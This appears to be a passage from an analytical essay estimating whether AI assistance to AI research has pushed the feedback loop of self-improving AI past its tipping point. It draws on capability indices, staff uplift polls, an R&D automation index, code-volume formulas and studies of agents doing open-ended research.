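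Even taken at face value, the polls do not show that the loop has passed its tipping point, which is a gain of about 15 per cent per ECI point. A twelvefold uplift would have been enough over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Opus 4.8, but staff were using a more capable internal model. If that model was 29 points above 3.7 Sonnet, the gain was about 9 per cent per point, and the loop was no stronger than in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. The doubling from 6 to 12 between the two polls would reach the tipping point only if the models staff used were less than 4.5 points apart. The gap was probably larger, because the polls were a few months apart and Anthropic, at twice its old pace, gains 4.5 points in about eight weeks.

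The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude leads this work under human supervision and that its own models made the ratings. A model may misjudge who led a piece of work, so the trend is more informative than the level, provided the same models did all the rating.

Todd, whom thezvi quotes, has extrapolated the index and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. He thinks near-complete automation by the end of that year is plausible. The date depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, while an exponential reaches it in November 2026. The exponential is very unlikely given METR's interviews, in which staff still described AI mainly as an assistant. Kwa's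 forecasting model, which METR published in February 2026, before the index jumped, put 99 per cent automation at around 2032.

### Turning eight times the code into researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note, Kwa also estimated what eight times as much code implies about a researcher's total output. He concluded that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. The note gives his own opinion, and other people at METR disagree with it. He had Claude check the mathematics, but not another person.

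The earlier formula for uplift shows how such a calculation can work. A researcher with a coding agent writes more code for two reasons: each hour of coding produces more, and it may now be worth spending more or fewer hours on coding. Together these give

code multiple = β^ε × uplift^(1−ε)

where β is again the speed-up in coding and ε is how easily code and other work replace each other. When ε is 1, the researcher spends the same share of time on coding as before, so eight times the code means that coding is eight times as fast. If coding took half of the researcher's time before AI, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The table gives the uplift for other values.

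| Share of time spent coding before AI | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The value of ε is hard to measure, but it barely matters here. The share of time spent coding matters much more, and uplift falls below 2 if that share was less than about a third.

The assumption about code quality matters just as much. If agents write twice as many lines for the same result, useful code has grown only fourfold, and the uplift in the middle case falls from 2.8 to 2. In Demirer and colleagues' study, lines of code grew about six times as much as commits did. If Anthropic's lines of code had outgrown its useful code by the same ratio, the uplift would be only about 1.15. That case is extreme, because Anthropic counts only merged code, but it shows that an eightfold rise in lines can establish little without a measure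 of what the code does.

Even if Anthropic's researchers are far more than twice as productive, the company's research may not have sped up in proportion. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, a twelvefold increase in labour multiplies research effort by only about 2.3.

### The public index and OpenAI's records

The public ECI is not rising twice as fast as before. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with about 15 since April 2024. The rate is also about 16 if measured from the time of METR's break, because the best score rose 13 points in the nine and a half months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. If Gemini 3 Pro's true score was at the bottom of its confidence interval, the rate would be nearly 20, still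 only a third faster than before.

Part of the difference comes from which models the data cover. The public record covers the best released model from any company, so Anthropic can improve faster than the record does while it catches up with a competitor. The AECI data also include unreleased models. thezvi thinks these rule out a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by the old rate of progress, though he accepts that someone who saw only the released models could argue for it. Adding recent models that were not yet public raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to METR's 1.9.

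The two indices may also differ in their choice of benchmarks. Todd wrote that outside observers found Mythos Preview to be on trend on the public index, while Anthropic's own version showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter replied that both results came from the same Anthropic data, in which case the difference would come from how the data were analyzed. Todd also argued that AI was probably helping Anthropic's researchers too little at that point to explain Mythos, which agrees with METR's view that other causes were important early on.

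OpenAI developed both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the public figures also describe OpenAI's progress. The company uses coding agents heavily, yet its best released models improved at close to the industry's earlier pace. Either the agents helped OpenAI's research less, or other inputs grew more slowly there, or its best models were still unreleased. Any of these would be a reason to be cautious about applying METR's result to the whole industry.

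OpenAI's internal measures don't give a comparable rate. The success rates in *Research acceleration* rose during 2026, but the company did not use them to estimate the pace of its research. In September it said it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI aims to have an AI system by March 2028 that can advance deep learning research. On that timetable, the fully automated loop, where returns to research might exceed the tipping point, would come well after the period METR studied.

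Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran the experiment that Salvaggio described. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

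Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained better models. The results are still compatible with a doubled pace, because people at Anthropic choose the questions and drop the approaches that fail, while AI does much of the engineering in between. Kirgis and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to whether AI can take over the tasks people still do. If it can't, the loop will strengthen much less than an extrapolation of the automation index suggests.

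### A one-time step or a continuing acceleration

As explained earlier, a steady loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − strength), so we can compare METR's result with the estimates of the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 would make progress about 2.3 times as fast as with no loop. If AI caused 80 per cent of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone made progress 1.72 times as fast, which implies a strength of 0.42. With the same 80 per cent share, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times implies strengths from about 0.2 to 0.6. All of these strengths are below the tipping point of 1.

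This calculation assumes that the loop had no strength before October 2025 and that the pace has already settled at its new level. The loop is stronger than calculated if the pace is still rising, and weaker if part of the acceleration was a single jump. The next table shows four ways a company that used to gain 15 points a year could gain 30 in the first year.

| What happened | Points in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
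|---|---|---|---|
| One unusually good model | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| AI makes research effort four times as large, once | 30 | 18 | 16 |
| AI's help keeps growing, with a loop strength of 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The loop has passed its tipping point | 30 | 45 | 68 |

The second row assumes that all progress comes from algorithms, that efficiency and outside research effort used to triple each year, and that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard. Research effort stays four times as large as it would have been, but the extra progress soon uses up the easier ideas. The last row is only an illustration, in which each year brings 50% more progress than the year before.

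Under the same assumptions, sustaining the doubled pace in the third row requires AI to multiply research effort by 2 at the start, 6 after one year and 18 after two. A twelvefold gain in labour would multiply it by only about 2.3. Anthropic's progress would therefore slow unless uplift keeps rising quickly. However, METR saw no strong diminishing returns, so the difficulty of finding new ideas may be rising more slowly than the example assumes.

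The rate of progress can also double and stay there for years without accelerating further. Epoch AI found that two straight lines best fit the acceleration of 2024, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The public index has since stayed close to its new slope. A new training method was enough to produce this change, and there was no sign that each improvement was making the next one faster.

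Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview already gives some evidence on which path the company is following. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of that analysis, gives the change in the AECI's slope for three possible break dates. The slope rose 1.86-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and twofold with a break at Sonnet 4.5, the two releases on either side of METR's October 2025 break. A break at Opus 4.6 gives a 4.3-fold rise but leaves very few models after it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked at the time whether Mythos was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

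METR's ratio of 1.9, with several more models in the data, is almost the same as in the spring. It should have fallen as Anthropic added later models if Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump, and risen if progress had kept accelerating. The result therefore favours a steady, steeper line, although the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough to include either alternative.

A few more months of scores won't be enough to distinguish the third path from the fourth, because the two would differ by roughly seven points over six months, about the width of the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro. A full year of models finished after October 2026 would be much more informative, especially alongside data on the growth in staff and in chips of every kind. The release of Model 4 or a successor will provide another check. A company that has advanced at twice its old pace for a year should be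 about 15 points ahead of its former trend, and a lead that large should show up on the public index.

Anthropic's slowdown will complicate the comparison. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Slower progress in 2027 could result from these delays, so it wouldn't by itself show that the loop is fading. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides which work counts as capabilities research.

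The 14-day rule could still help measure a new model's effect on research. Safety and security research is exempt, so those teams can use the model immediately while capabilities teams keep using the old one. Comparing how much each group gets done before and after it switches would help separate the effect of the new model from that of people's growing use of AI, which He and colleagues could not do. Two weeks is a short time for measuring research, but Anthropic could combine results from several models.

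Benchmarks can't show whether the extra capability leads to more discoveries. In an August 2026 note listed by METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such an effect in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Repeating that count each year would test the doubling outside well-specified tasks. The record for algorithms is the most relevant to the feedback loop, because AI research has to produce better algorithms to strengthen the next model.
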